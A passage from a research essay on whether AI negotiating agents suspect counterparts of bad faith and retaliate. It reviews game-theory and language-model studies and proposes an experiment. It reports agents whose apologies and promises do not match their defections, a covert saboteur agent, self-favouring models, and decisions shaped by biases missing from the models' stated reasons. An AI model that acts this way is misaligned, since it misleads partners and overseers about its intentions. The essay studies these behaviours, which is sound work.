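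An amTFT agent at least returns to cooperation after each punishment, and Baumann recommends that kind of restraint. He thinks punishments should be proportionate, and that agents with different notions of fairness can often still cooperate to some extent even when they can't fully agree. He sketches an agent that estimates how cooperative its partner is and matches that level, or is perhaps slightly more cooperative, but he leaves testing it to future work.

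### How far the parallel with naive realism goes

An amTFT agent that maximises the players' total reward judges every move by that one standard of cooperation. Its rule for detecting defection doesn't allow for a partner who is cooperating by another standard. More facts wouldn't help, because the agent already has the rules and both players' rewards, just as Ana and Ben have both read the time sheet. In this respect, it behaves as Ross and Ward's first two tenets would predict.

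But the agent has no counterpart to the third tenet, because it doesn't explain its partner's behaviour. The debit is the same whether the partner is principled, greedy or malfunctioning. The ultimatum experiments suggest that people do care about the difference. The agents in the amTFT experiments also didn't reason their way to a convenient norm, because the researchers assigned their norms. These experiments show that a clash of norms can be enough to cause punishment, but they aren't evidence that AI agents accuse anyone of bad faith.

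The norm-adaptive agent checks only whether its partner's behaviour fits a welfare function on its list, not whether the partner is sincere. A selfish partner whose demands happened to fit would pass this check.

Baumann's proposed agent comes closer to forming an opinion of its partner, because it uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of how cooperative the partner is. To do this, it needs the probability that a cooperative partner would make each move. Baumann suggests that in a symmetric game where both players can see everything, the agent could use its own probabilities of making those moves. In an asymmetric game, this shortcut could reproduce Ana's mistake. An agent that would never take the Disagreement coin while cooperating would conclude that a partner who takes it is almost certainly uncooperative, much as Ana assumed that only 5% of sincere partners would claim equal shares.

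### Work since 2021

Stastny and colleagues trained small neural networks and even simpler policies separately for each game. Newer studies address parts of the problem, mostly using language models, which can discuss principles as well as act on them. Whether these models retaliate in repeated games is a separate question.

Different kinds of negotiators seem to bargain differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people trading chips tended to offer one for one, while agents running on GPT-4o, now an old model, generally offered more chips than they asked for. Agents that used Bayesian calculations had their offers rejected often but earned the most.

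Some seemingly relevant tests can't produce a normative disagreement. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of games for models that process images, includes one in which two players choose between a red and a blue block for payoffs of (2, 1) or (1, 2). Because the payoffs mirror each other, a fair coin would satisfy every impartial rule. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents can report each other for breaking norms, but their instructions all contain the same norms. In the simplest version, any reported agent is removed and earns nothing more. Since the agents are competing, one could gain by reporting an innocent rival.

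*GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares how often language models reach the outcome with the highest total payoff when paired with themselves and with other models. On average they did worse with other models (0.57 against 0.63), but in games like B and S they did 6 points better, because two copies of the same model tend to insist on their own preferred options in the same way. The researchers calculated the results for mixed pairings from separate runs in which no model knew anything about its opponent, so the models could not adapt or retaliate.

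A norm-adaptive agent has to work out its partner's norm from the partner's behaviour, and language models may be bad at this. *NormGym* (2026) placed them in communities with unfamiliar norms and found that they learned only from their own violations, not from watching others follow or break the rules. Training them to predict which actions were allowed, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat. Unless they improve, such agents may need a partner to punish them before they notice that the partner follows a different norm.

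Another option, suggested by Stastny and colleagues, is to train agents to deliberate together about which fairness principle to use. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) takes a similar approach, training language models on negotiation dialogues. On test cases, the average dialogue score rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 during training, and the lowest rose from about 1.6 to 3.9. But better dialogues don't guarantee that two separately trained models with different norms would agree.

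Talking also makes it possible to lie, and an agent that changes its norm whenever a partner claims to hold a different one would be very easy to cheat. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents make commitments to each other based on their values, and asks how to stop an agent from falsely claiming a principled commitment. The amTFT agents never faced this problem, because they could only move around a board or choose between B and S.

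## Whether language models attribute bias or malice to others

An amTFT agent can punish a partner without having an opinion of it, but language models give opinions of people when asked. Psychologists have begun to compare these opinions with human ones. So far, the models seem more charitable than people, at least when judging a man in a story who has done nothing to them.

### A whistleblower's motives

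*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story that Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues wrote for human participants. The reader plays a physician whose colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for services he never provided. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

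Participants rate 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty ("do the right thing"), concern for others ("help others"), self-interest ("gain an advantage for themselves") and intent to harm ("humiliate others").

None of these is quite an attribution of bias or bad faith, because no statement is about whether Dr Bauer believes what he says. But someone who thinks Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate Dr Schmitt probably also thinks his concern about fraud is partly a pretext. That is closer to an attribution of bad faith than what most of the questions in the surveys of American voters measure.

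The human ratings came from samples of 125 and 742 people. The models answered as simulated members of the public, 200 for each version of the ending. Wu and Shi ran Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and four of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). They also reused the ratings of five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026). When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all ten models rated both unflattering motives lower than people did. The table gives the range of the shortfall in rating points. (Gemma's range for intent to harm includes the version in which he kept quiet.)

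| | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 to 1.24 | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| Four Claude models | 0.10 to 1.46 | 0.08 to 1.71 |
| Five older models | 0.56 to 1.89 | 0.69 to 2.35 |

The low ends of the Claude ranges are close to zero, so the newer models' answers were sometimes close to people's. All ten models also rated Dr Bauer's concern for others higher than people did.

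Wu and Dreher compared ratings of a Dr Bauer who stayed silent with ratings of one who reported a colleague. In one of the human samples, reporting raised the rating for intent to harm by 0.66 points and did not change the rating for concern for others. In the five older models, reporting raised the rating for concern for others by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while the rating for intent to harm barely changed or changed in different directions. People seem to attribute a little malice to someone who reports a colleague, which the models mostly don't do.

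People who saw more intent to harm also thought worse of Dr Bauer's character. This link was weaker in four of the five models. If the same were true in a negotiation, a model that suspected malice would hold it against its counterpart less than a person would. However, the models' ratings varied less than the human ones, which can distort the comparison.

Gemma's ratings were sometimes less generous than people's. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, it rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37) and concern for others (by 0.85). It gave him less credit but did not attribute more malice to him.

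### Whether the model is hiding its suspicions

A model may give low ratings for bias or malice only because developers train models to avoid saying nasty things about people. It might form a suspicion and leave it out of its answer. In a negotiating agent, a hidden suspicion could still affect what the agent does.

Wu and Shi tested this on Gemma with linear probes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether some property is present, in this case a particular motive. They trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. In the four versions, he does it because he thinks people should respect the rules, is worried about the dog, wants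 the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. Tom's action is the same in every version, so the probes can't learn the motive from it.

The researchers then gave Gemma the whistleblower story and took two readings just before it answered. The probe supplied the internal reading. For the expressed reading, they averaged the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability that Gemma would answer with each. They converted both to a common scale:

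index = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

The averages come from the everyday events. An index of 1 means that Gemma treats the story like a text that states the motive, and 0 means that Gemma treats the story like one that states the opposite motive. Duty and intent to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. If Gemma represented a suspicion internally but did not express it, its internal reading would be higher than its expressed one.

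| | Told compliance: internal | Told compliance: expressed | Told authorities: internal | Told authorities: expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For the two unflattering motives, Gemma's ratings didn't differ reliably from the internal readings. It rated malice low because, as far as the probes could detect, it represented little malice. For the two flattering motives, its ratings were much higher than the internal readings. It even rated Dr Bauer higher for duty than it rated people in texts that said outright they had acted from duty. So its charity comes partly from how it represents motives internally and partly from attributing extra virtue when it answers.

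The result for intent to harm is less clear than Wu and Shi suggest. The internal reading was higher both times, and both estimated differences are at the very edge of their 95% intervals (for the compliance department, −0.12 in an interval from −0.12 to 0.06). Gemma's answers may slightly understate the intent to harm that it represents internally. A probe also measures only one pattern in the activations, so a reading near zero doesn't rule out information about the motive elsewhere in the model.

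Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's activations, pushing them towards the activations for texts about intent to harm. At 88% of the full distance, Gemma's average rating for intent to harm matched the human average. But its rating for self-interest also rose almost to the human level, and pushing towards self-interest similarly raised the rating for intent to harm. If other models work like this, anything that makes an agent see Ben as self-interested might also make it see him as hostile, and Ana's difficulty is keeping those two judgments separate. This is a guess from one experiment. The results were also slightly odd, since both pushes made Gemma rate Dr Bauer as more caring.

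### When there is a reason for suspicion

Rating scales suggest motives to respondents, so Wu and Shi also tested which motives appeared in Gemma's output when none were listed. In an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have misled customers, and wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on how the story ended, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them named a hostile motive, such as wanting to embarrass the colleagues or get back at them. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending, and 0% to 1% of the completions contained a hostile motive.

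Then the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and 55% to 93% of Gemma's completions included a hostile motive. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair in his flat left the figure at 0% to 7%, so the increase came from the grudge rather than the extra text.

No human participants saw the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether Gemma overreacted; 90% of people might also have named revenge. The results also depend on another language model's sorting of the answers by motive, although its sorting of the human answers agreed fairly well with the original researchers' (a correlation of 0.91).

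Gemma was less charitable than people when Stephan kept quiet. It mentioned self-interest in all 100 completions, against 81% of the human answers.

Wu and Shi also gave the first story a reason for self-interest by adding that Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt were rivals for a position. Gemma's expressed reading for self-interest rose by 0.50, half the distance between texts about duty and texts about self-interest, but its internal reading rose by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. The grudge, by contrast, had raised the internal and expressed readings for intent to harm by similar amounts (0.24 and 0.20). A model's output may therefore also express more suspicion than a probe can detect inside the model.

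The probe readings, the free text and the changes to the activations all come from Gemma, a model with 12 billion parameters. Only the pattern in the ratings appears in all ten models.

These results bear on fairness disputes only by inference. Dr Bauer had no obvious stake in reporting the fraud, but Ben gains 20 from equal shares, as anyone with the time sheet can see. His case is closer to the story with the rival than to the original, and after a week of angry emails it would resemble the story with the grudge. A model that attributes good motives to a stranger may therefore attribute bad ones to a counterpart who profits from his own principle. The story in which Dr Bauer stays silent is another reason for caution. Gemma may have attributed good motives because it approved of reporting fraud, and an agent that considers proportional shares correct won't approve of Ben's claim.

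Bayes' rule shows how much the default could matter. Suppose an agent acts for Ana and shares her mistaken belief that only 5% of sincere partners would claim equal shares. The free-text percentages can roughly stand in for the agent's suspicion before Ben speaks, although they measure hostility rather than pretence. If the agent starts at 1%, like Gemma without the grudge, Ben's claim raises its suspicion to only 15%. If it starts at 10%, like the human participants, its suspicion rises to 67%. If it starts at 55%, like Gemma at the low end with the grudge, its suspicion rises to 96%. Very low initial suspicion would protect Ben from Ana's mistake, but only if the agent's suspicion was still that low when he made his claim.

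### Suspicion between negotiating agents

No published study seems to have given a language model a counterpart who sincerely holds a different fairness ideal and asked it whether the counterpart is biased or pretending. Some papers are related only in title. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025), for example, uses language models to score people's answers to a test of how readily they see hostility in others, but doesn't give the models the test.

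The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026). Five agents negotiate over a project in 20 successive games, and a deal needs four votes. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail and has a respectable cover story. The others want a deal, but one or two of them have instructions to bargain hard. After each game, the agents rate how much they trust each other, so they have to tell a saboteur from someone who is merely stubborn. This is similar to Ana's problem with Ben.

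The models were mostly good at identifying the saboteur. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game, in the games with two hard bargainers, the honest agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5% to 100% of assessments.

Gemini did worst when it scored the other parties on a fixed list of behaviours, such as how often they cast a deciding vote against a deal. With this method, it ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. When it voted on an acceptable offer from a party it distrusted, that party was the saboteur only 27% to 30% of the time, and was usually an honest hard bargainer. With every other method, for either model, the distrusted party was the saboteur in at least 69% of such votes. These results show how a checklist can penalise people for being difficult, though the 10% isn't a false accusation rate, because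 ranking someone low isn't the same as accusing them.

The agents' private notes sometimes mention good faith. One agent wrote that its low trust in the aviation-safety party meant it should "doubt their good faith", even though the party's explanation was consistent with its past votes. The party was the saboteur, so the agent was right to doubt it. But an honest party with the same low trust score would have had just as much trouble getting others to believe its reasons.

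Without trust scores, the agents discussed a proposer's credibility in only 1.5% to 2.3% of votes. With the scores, Gemini judged the proposer in 20% to 63% of votes and Grok in 91% to 99%. Suspicion was similarly rare in Gemma's free text until something in the story prompted it, as the designers' trust scores did here.

Agents that could choose their own grounds for trust gave about three-quarters of the weight, together, to a party's consistency with its stated priorities and its willingness to compromise. Ben would do well on consistency but badly on compromise. An agent that counts compromise as a sign of trustworthiness will tend to distrust anyone who won't compromise on a principle.

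But nobody in these games defended a principle of fairness. The parties knew they wanted different things. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, another negotiation study, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents with information about a counterpart's preferences modelled those preferences accurately and early. With that skill, Ana's agent would know how much Ben wants the extra 20, but not whether he thinks he deserves it.

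### Expecting agreement and favouring one's own side

There is more evidence on the earlier steps, in which people expect others to agree with them and favour their own side. Language models show versions of both tendencies.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral for the false consensus effect. They used four stories from Ross, Greene and House (1977), including one about whether students should write a term paper alone or in groups. They told each model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, though generally less strongly than people do.

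Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because each model's own choices hardly varied. They had each model play 40 students who differed in name, gender and nationality, and in three stories out of four all 40 made the same choice. In a story about whether to sign a document, all of GPT-4's and LLaMA 2's students signed, while all of Claude 3's and Mixtral's refused. If a model had predicted that others would choose as it did, the prediction would have been right for copies of itself but could have been completely wrong for a different model.

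An agent could badly overestimate the chance of bad faith by treating its own repeated answers as a survey, because 40 answers from one model are closer to a single opinion than to 40. Suppose it generates 40 answers to whether proportional shares are fair, and all of them are yes. By Laplace's rule, it would put the chance that the next person disagrees at 1/42, or 2.4%, which is lower than Ana's 5%. Starting from her 20% suspicion, it would then calculate a 90% chance that Ben is acting in bad faith.

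The experiment shows that models project their views onto others, but not that they treat their own view as what the facts require. Some projection is sensible, as Dawes pointed out. The experiment also did not present the models with anyone who disagreed, so it did not test how they explain disagreement.

Models can also favour themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and Gemini's with bad ones 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model was not told its name, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The preference returned when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and it favoured Gemini almost every time when they told it that it was Gemini.

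This favouritism is a little like the motorcycle case, where people favoured the side the experimenters had assigned them. An agent instructed "You represent Ana" might do the same. But the experiment measured which names a model links with good words. Lehr and colleagues found similar favouritism when models assessed job candidates and technology proposals. Those tasks are closer to real decisions, but they don't involve judging a fair share. A model can also favour its own side without treating its own view as objective.

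According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), models rate their own texts above those of other models even when human judges find the texts equally good. Lehr and colleagues mention a less self-serving explanation, that a model may favor a certain style and therefore also write in it.

Telling a model that it wrote a statement can even make it agree with the statement less. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, and varied the stated author. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when told it was their own. All four agreed less when the author was supposedly a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85%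 when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

So a model may judge Ben's argument for equal shares differently depending on whether Ben or a neutral adviser makes it. Naive realism involves the opposite inference, in which Ana first dislikes the claim and then looks for something wrong with Ben. In Germani and Spitale's study, the models' evaluations of a claim changed with its author, but the models didn't have to explain why anyone would sincerely hold it.

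Models also have something like half of a bias blind spot. In tests of seven models, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found several features that changed decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions without appearing among the models' stated reasons. These features, reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, included gender, religion and how formally an applicant wrote. A model's written reasoning can therefore seem unbiased when its decision is biased, much as Ana finds only good reasons when she examines her own thinking. The other half of the blind spot is seeing such biases more readily in others. To test for it, researchers would have to ask the same model how much it thinks irrelevant features affect its own decisions and another judge's, then compare both answers with the actual effects.

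## Whether language-model agents retaliate over disagreement

A model that gives charitable answers about Ben may still treat him harshly. Kennedy and Pronin found that people become more combative towards someone they think is biased, but Wu and Shi's models rated Dr Bauer's motives without having to deal with him. Most studies of how models treat a partner record the model's moves in a game but not how it judges the partner. A few recent ones record judgments or messages as well as moves.

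### How models answer a defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

Older models responded to defection in very different ways. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4 with a programmed partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and then cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used games of 100 rounds against partners that defected at random. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely retaliated when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated.

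GPT-4 may have been taking advantage of a partner that never retaliated, rather than punishing it. When Akata and colleagues told the model in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate, the model defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) calculated how often each of 25 newer models cooperated just after its partner cooperated and just after its partner defected. The table shows four of these models. The last column is the difference between the two rates.

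| | After cooperation | After defection | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whether its partner had cooperated or defected, so it wasn't retaliating. A better sign of retaliation is how much less often a model cooperates after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 responded most strongly of the four models, although it is also the most cooperative model in the study. The comparison is rough because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, once per strategy in each game, while the other three also played against other models.

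Affonso describes Gemini 3 Flash as holding grudges because it almost never cooperated after a defection. But tit-for-tat never does either, and it goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does. A model that holds a grudge keeps defecting even then. These two percentages don't show whether Gemini did so, but pairing it with a partner that defects only once, like the one GPT-4 faced, would be a good test.

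A new version of a model may also behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the wording of the prompt also heavily influences how a model plays.

The larger difficulty is that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always earns more in a given round by defecting. With the payoffs above, the gain is 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. A model that defects after its partner does may therefore be punishing the partner, protecting itself from another loss or just taking the better payoff. Retaliation is easier to recognise when the person retaliating loses money by it, as Ana does when she holds back the files and a responder in the ultimatum game does by rejecting an offer.

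Models also defect when they have nothing to retaliate for. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when its partner could no longer respond.

### What a model knows about its partner

When Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3 after the same single defection. People are also more forgiving when they know that others can make mistakes.

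This is the best evidence here that an innocent explanation can prevent retaliation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had previously thought its partner was hostile. Forgiveness also makes sense for a selfish player if partners sometimes defect by accident, because a player who never forgives will lose many good partners. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4 why it thought the partner had defected.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 played against partners with different reputations. Cooperation averaged 61.9 with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5 with those who had a bad one. The partner's strategy mattered much more. Cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionist ones, who aimed to gain more than the other player. The researchers conclude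 that reputation shaped the models' early moves, while the partner's strategy mattered more as the game went on. The emotions partners displayed had no overall effect.

So these models act on a bad opinion of a partner, at least when someone else supplies it. They may have been punishing the partner for its reputation, or they may have been using the reputation to predict what the partner would do next. Ana's agent would have to form its own opinion from Ben's claim, and this experiment can't show whether it would act on that opinion the same way.

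### Blame and compromise

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured what agents thought of a partner's part in a result and how far they accommodated that partner in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* They paired 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. They gave each agent a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking persona to make the agents differ.

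The players looked for food at one of nine locations. Locations further out offered more food but a higher chance of a predator attack. After practising alone, each player worked with a partner for 60 rounds. Each player predicted where the other would go and then chose a location. The pair ended up at the midpoint of their choices and shared the gain or loss equally. Each player then rated their own share of the credit or blame, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

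Agents and people both moved towards their partners' choices. From round to round, people also moved about 0.147 steps in the opposite direction for each step their partner had just moved. This brings the two closer if the partner is approaching. The figure for agents was 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

Okada and colleagues call this adjustment reciprocity. It also makes people move away when a partner does, so an agent without it would not respond in kind to either a concession or a withdrawal. But people might reciprocate for a more selfish reason. The pair ends up at the midpoint, so someone who likes the current midpoint can keep it there by countering the partner's moves.

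People claimed more credit for successes than they accepted blame for failures. The average difference, which the researchers call egocentric bias, was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents.

To test whether this bias was associated with less compromise, the researchers estimated how much weight each player gave to the choice they expected their partner to make. A weight of 1 means matching that choice, 0 means ignoring it, and a negative weight means moving away from it. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. Players who gave their partners more weight tended to show less egocentric bias, with a correlation of −0.25 for people and −0.15 for agents. After the researchers controlled for the distance between partners' choices, the correlation was −0.13 for people and −0.04 for agents. The agents' correlation was no longer significant,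 so their judgments of responsibility didn't predict how far they compromised.

These correlations are weak evidence that agents differ from people. The correlation of −0.13 among people accounts for less than 2% of the variation, and its difference from the agents' −0.04 falls just short of statistical significance. The agents also gave the middle rating in 74% of rounds, and ratings that vary so little can't predict much, even if the agents' actual views of their partners do affect their behavior.

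The study used only Llama 3.3 70B, the one model in Affonso's results that cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, so its weak reciprocity may not extend to other models. The task also involved risk rather than fairness. Partners always received equal shares, which left no reason to suspect either of taking too much, and blaming a partner for a predator attack is very different from accusing it of bad faith.

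### What agents say and what they do next

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told two copies of the same model how a round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a short message and picked a reason from a list. After seeing the other's message, it chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points.

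Some agents learned that they had cooperated while their partner defected, so they received 10 penalty points and the partner received none. In the second experiment, Mistral Large 3 responded by defecting in 59 of 60 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39, Claude Opus 4.8 in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2.

Gemini's choices look more like retaliation than plain selfishness or self-protection. When both agents had defected, they almost always cooperated in the next round. A purely cautious agent should have been about as wary then as when only its partner had defected, because in both situations the partner had defected and then apologised. But when only the partner had defected, the other agent was 10 points worse off. Gemini may have been retaliating, or it may just have been reacting to being behind, as the underdogs in the Jena experiment seem to have done.

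The agents' words often didn't match their moves. Mistral apologised every time its partner had defected against it, although it had nothing to apologise for. In the first experiment, when the agents knew only the outcome of the last round, both agents apologised in all 30 of these exchanges and then both defected.

Apologies also predicted different behaviour in different models. After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, Claude cooperated about 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated about 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. An agent's stated reason was no more reliable a guide to what followed. When agents that had just exploited a partner said they wanted to repair trust, both agents then cooperated about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral.

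Giving up points didn't always help either. When GPT-5.5 exploited its partner, it took over some of the partner's penalty in 29 of 30 cases, and both agents cooperated afterwards in all 29. Mistral took over some of the penalty in all 30 cases, but both agents cooperated afterwards only once. The agents chose for themselves whether to apologise or pay, so these figures can't show what caused the next move.

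A person whose partner promised to cooperate and then defected would probably call it bad faith, but some of these agents seem to have been confused. In the instructions, Option A meant defecting, but Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended that both sides choose Option A as a way to cooperate. In the second experiment, Mistral sent this advice in all 30 cases in which its partner had exploited it. It then followed its own advice each time, but it was wrong about which option was cooperative. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that the mismatches between what agents promised and what they did don't establish deliberate deception.

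In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), small open models played characters in a similar game and talked before each choice. Talk of money and vengeance was more common when players chose to steal, and talk of friendship was more common when they chose to split. But the instructions described one character as someone who retaliates if betrayed. Instructions like that can produce both the vengeful talk and the stealing, so the talk isn't evidence that suspicion caused the choice.

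### Understanding a counterpart without acting on it

A model can also judge its counterpart correctly but make little use of that judgment. In the study by Cosentino and colleagues, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, model and warranty. When the researchers told only the seller what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance, but the information clearly didn't give the seller the expected advantage.

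Sellers understood what the buyer wanted and moved their offers towards it, but usually got nothing in return on the terms they cared about most. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't make the deals more efficient. When both sides knew each other's preferences, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% with this requirement.

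GPT-4 had a similar problem in Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes game, which has the same structure as the B and S game. It failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do to share the benefits. GPT-4 could predict the partner's moves, but it coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict each move before making its own.

These studies were about preferences and moves, not sincerity. But if the same gap exists for judgments of sincerity, Ana's agent could correctly conclude that Ben believes in equal shares and still insist on 80. More accurate judgments of Ben might not be enough to change how it bargains.

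### Retaliation without accusation, and accusation without retaliation

An agent can retaliate without accusing anyone, as the amTFT agents did. Ufeoshi and colleagues' list of reasons for apologising or not apologising did not include blaming the partner, and Mistral's agents expressed regret and then defected in the same exchanges. Searching their messages for accusations would not have predicted those defections.

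There is less evidence of agents accusing a partner and then not retaliating. Okada and colleagues' agents sometimes assigned most of the blame to their partners, but their egocentric bias was a poor predictor of how far they compromised. In one of Ufeoshi and colleagues' exchanges, a Gemini agent complained that it had been cooperating for both their sakes and warned that it would defect if its partner kept defecting. It then cooperated. The agent was complaining about its partner's behaviour rather than its sincerity, but the exchange shows that an agent can object to a partner's actions without retaliating.

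Measuring whether an agent suspects bad faith therefore doesn't measure whether it retaliates, or vice versa. Ana's agent might describe Ben as sincere and still hold back the files because its rule treats any claim above 40 as defection. That would hurt Ben more than if the agent called his talk of partnership a pretext but accepted 60 because 60 is better than nothing. Nobody seems to have recorded both an agent's view of its counterpart's sincerity and its next move in the same dispute about fairness, so it isn't known how often a suspicion of bad faith leads an agent to retaliate.

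## How to test an AI agent for unfounded accusations of bad faith

An experiment on Ana and Ben's division could record both how an agent judges its counterpart and what it does next. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The agent would negotiate for Ana. The experimenters would script Ben's part and decide in advance whether he is sincere, so they would know which accusations are false.

### Finding the agent's own fairness ideal

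The agent first divides 120 between two strangers, one of whom worked 80 hours and the other 40. If it gives the first stranger 80, it seems to favour proportional shares, and if it gives them 60, equal shares. A second division of 120, between strangers who worked 90 and 30 hours, tests whether the agent is following a rule. The stranger who worked 90 hours would get 90 under proportional shares and 60 under equal shares, so an agent that gave them 80 again would be following neither.

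The experimenters should do this before the agent has a side, because people's principles tend to change with their interests. In *Sharing the Fruit of Labor* (Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues, 2012), pairs produced a sum of money together and then divided it in an ultimatum game. Proposers who had produced less than half divided it equally, while those who had produced more than half made offers between equal and proportional shares. *The consistency of fairness rules* (Ubeda, 2014) compared the same people's choices in different situations and found that far fewer fairness rules remained once those choices had to be consistent.

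Once the agent has its role, a fresh copy of it can answer the question about the strangers again. Any shift towards Ana's interest would be the agent's own self-serving bias, which is worth knowing before studying what the agent thinks of Ben's bias.

### Scripting a sincere partner and an opportunist

Suppose the agent favours pay by the hour. Ben claims 60 in every version of the test, but his record on earlier jobs varies. He worked 80 hours on each of those jobs and his partner worked 40. If Ben is sincere, he asked for equal shares then too, which cost him 20 each time. If he is an opportunist, he asked for pay by the hour and took 80.

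The agent sees none, one or three of these earlier jobs. If it sees none, the two Bens look identical, so it should accuse them equally often. A clear difference would mean that the script contained some other clue to which Ben the agent was dealing with.

With the mix of partners assumed earlier, the probability that Ben is acting in bad faith is 31% given his claim alone. If one bluffer in ten would have kept to equal shares on an earlier job to build a reputation, seeing Ben keep to them lowers the probability to about 7%, while seeing him switch raises it to about 50%.

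It goes no higher because partners who are biased but sincere switch too. The experimenters should therefore include both kinds of switcher, and can write a private note for each that the agent never sees. The bluffing Ben's note admits that Ana deserves more, while the biased Ben's note shows that he believes both of his arguments. The agent can't use the record to tell them apart, so accusing the biased Ben is an understandable mistake. Accusing a Ben who has repeatedly given up 20 for his principle is much harder to excuse, so the experimenters should report the false accusation rate for him separately from the rate for the biased Ben.

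They also need to vary whether Ben's rule matches the agent's without changing what he asks for. They can do this by changing the hours:

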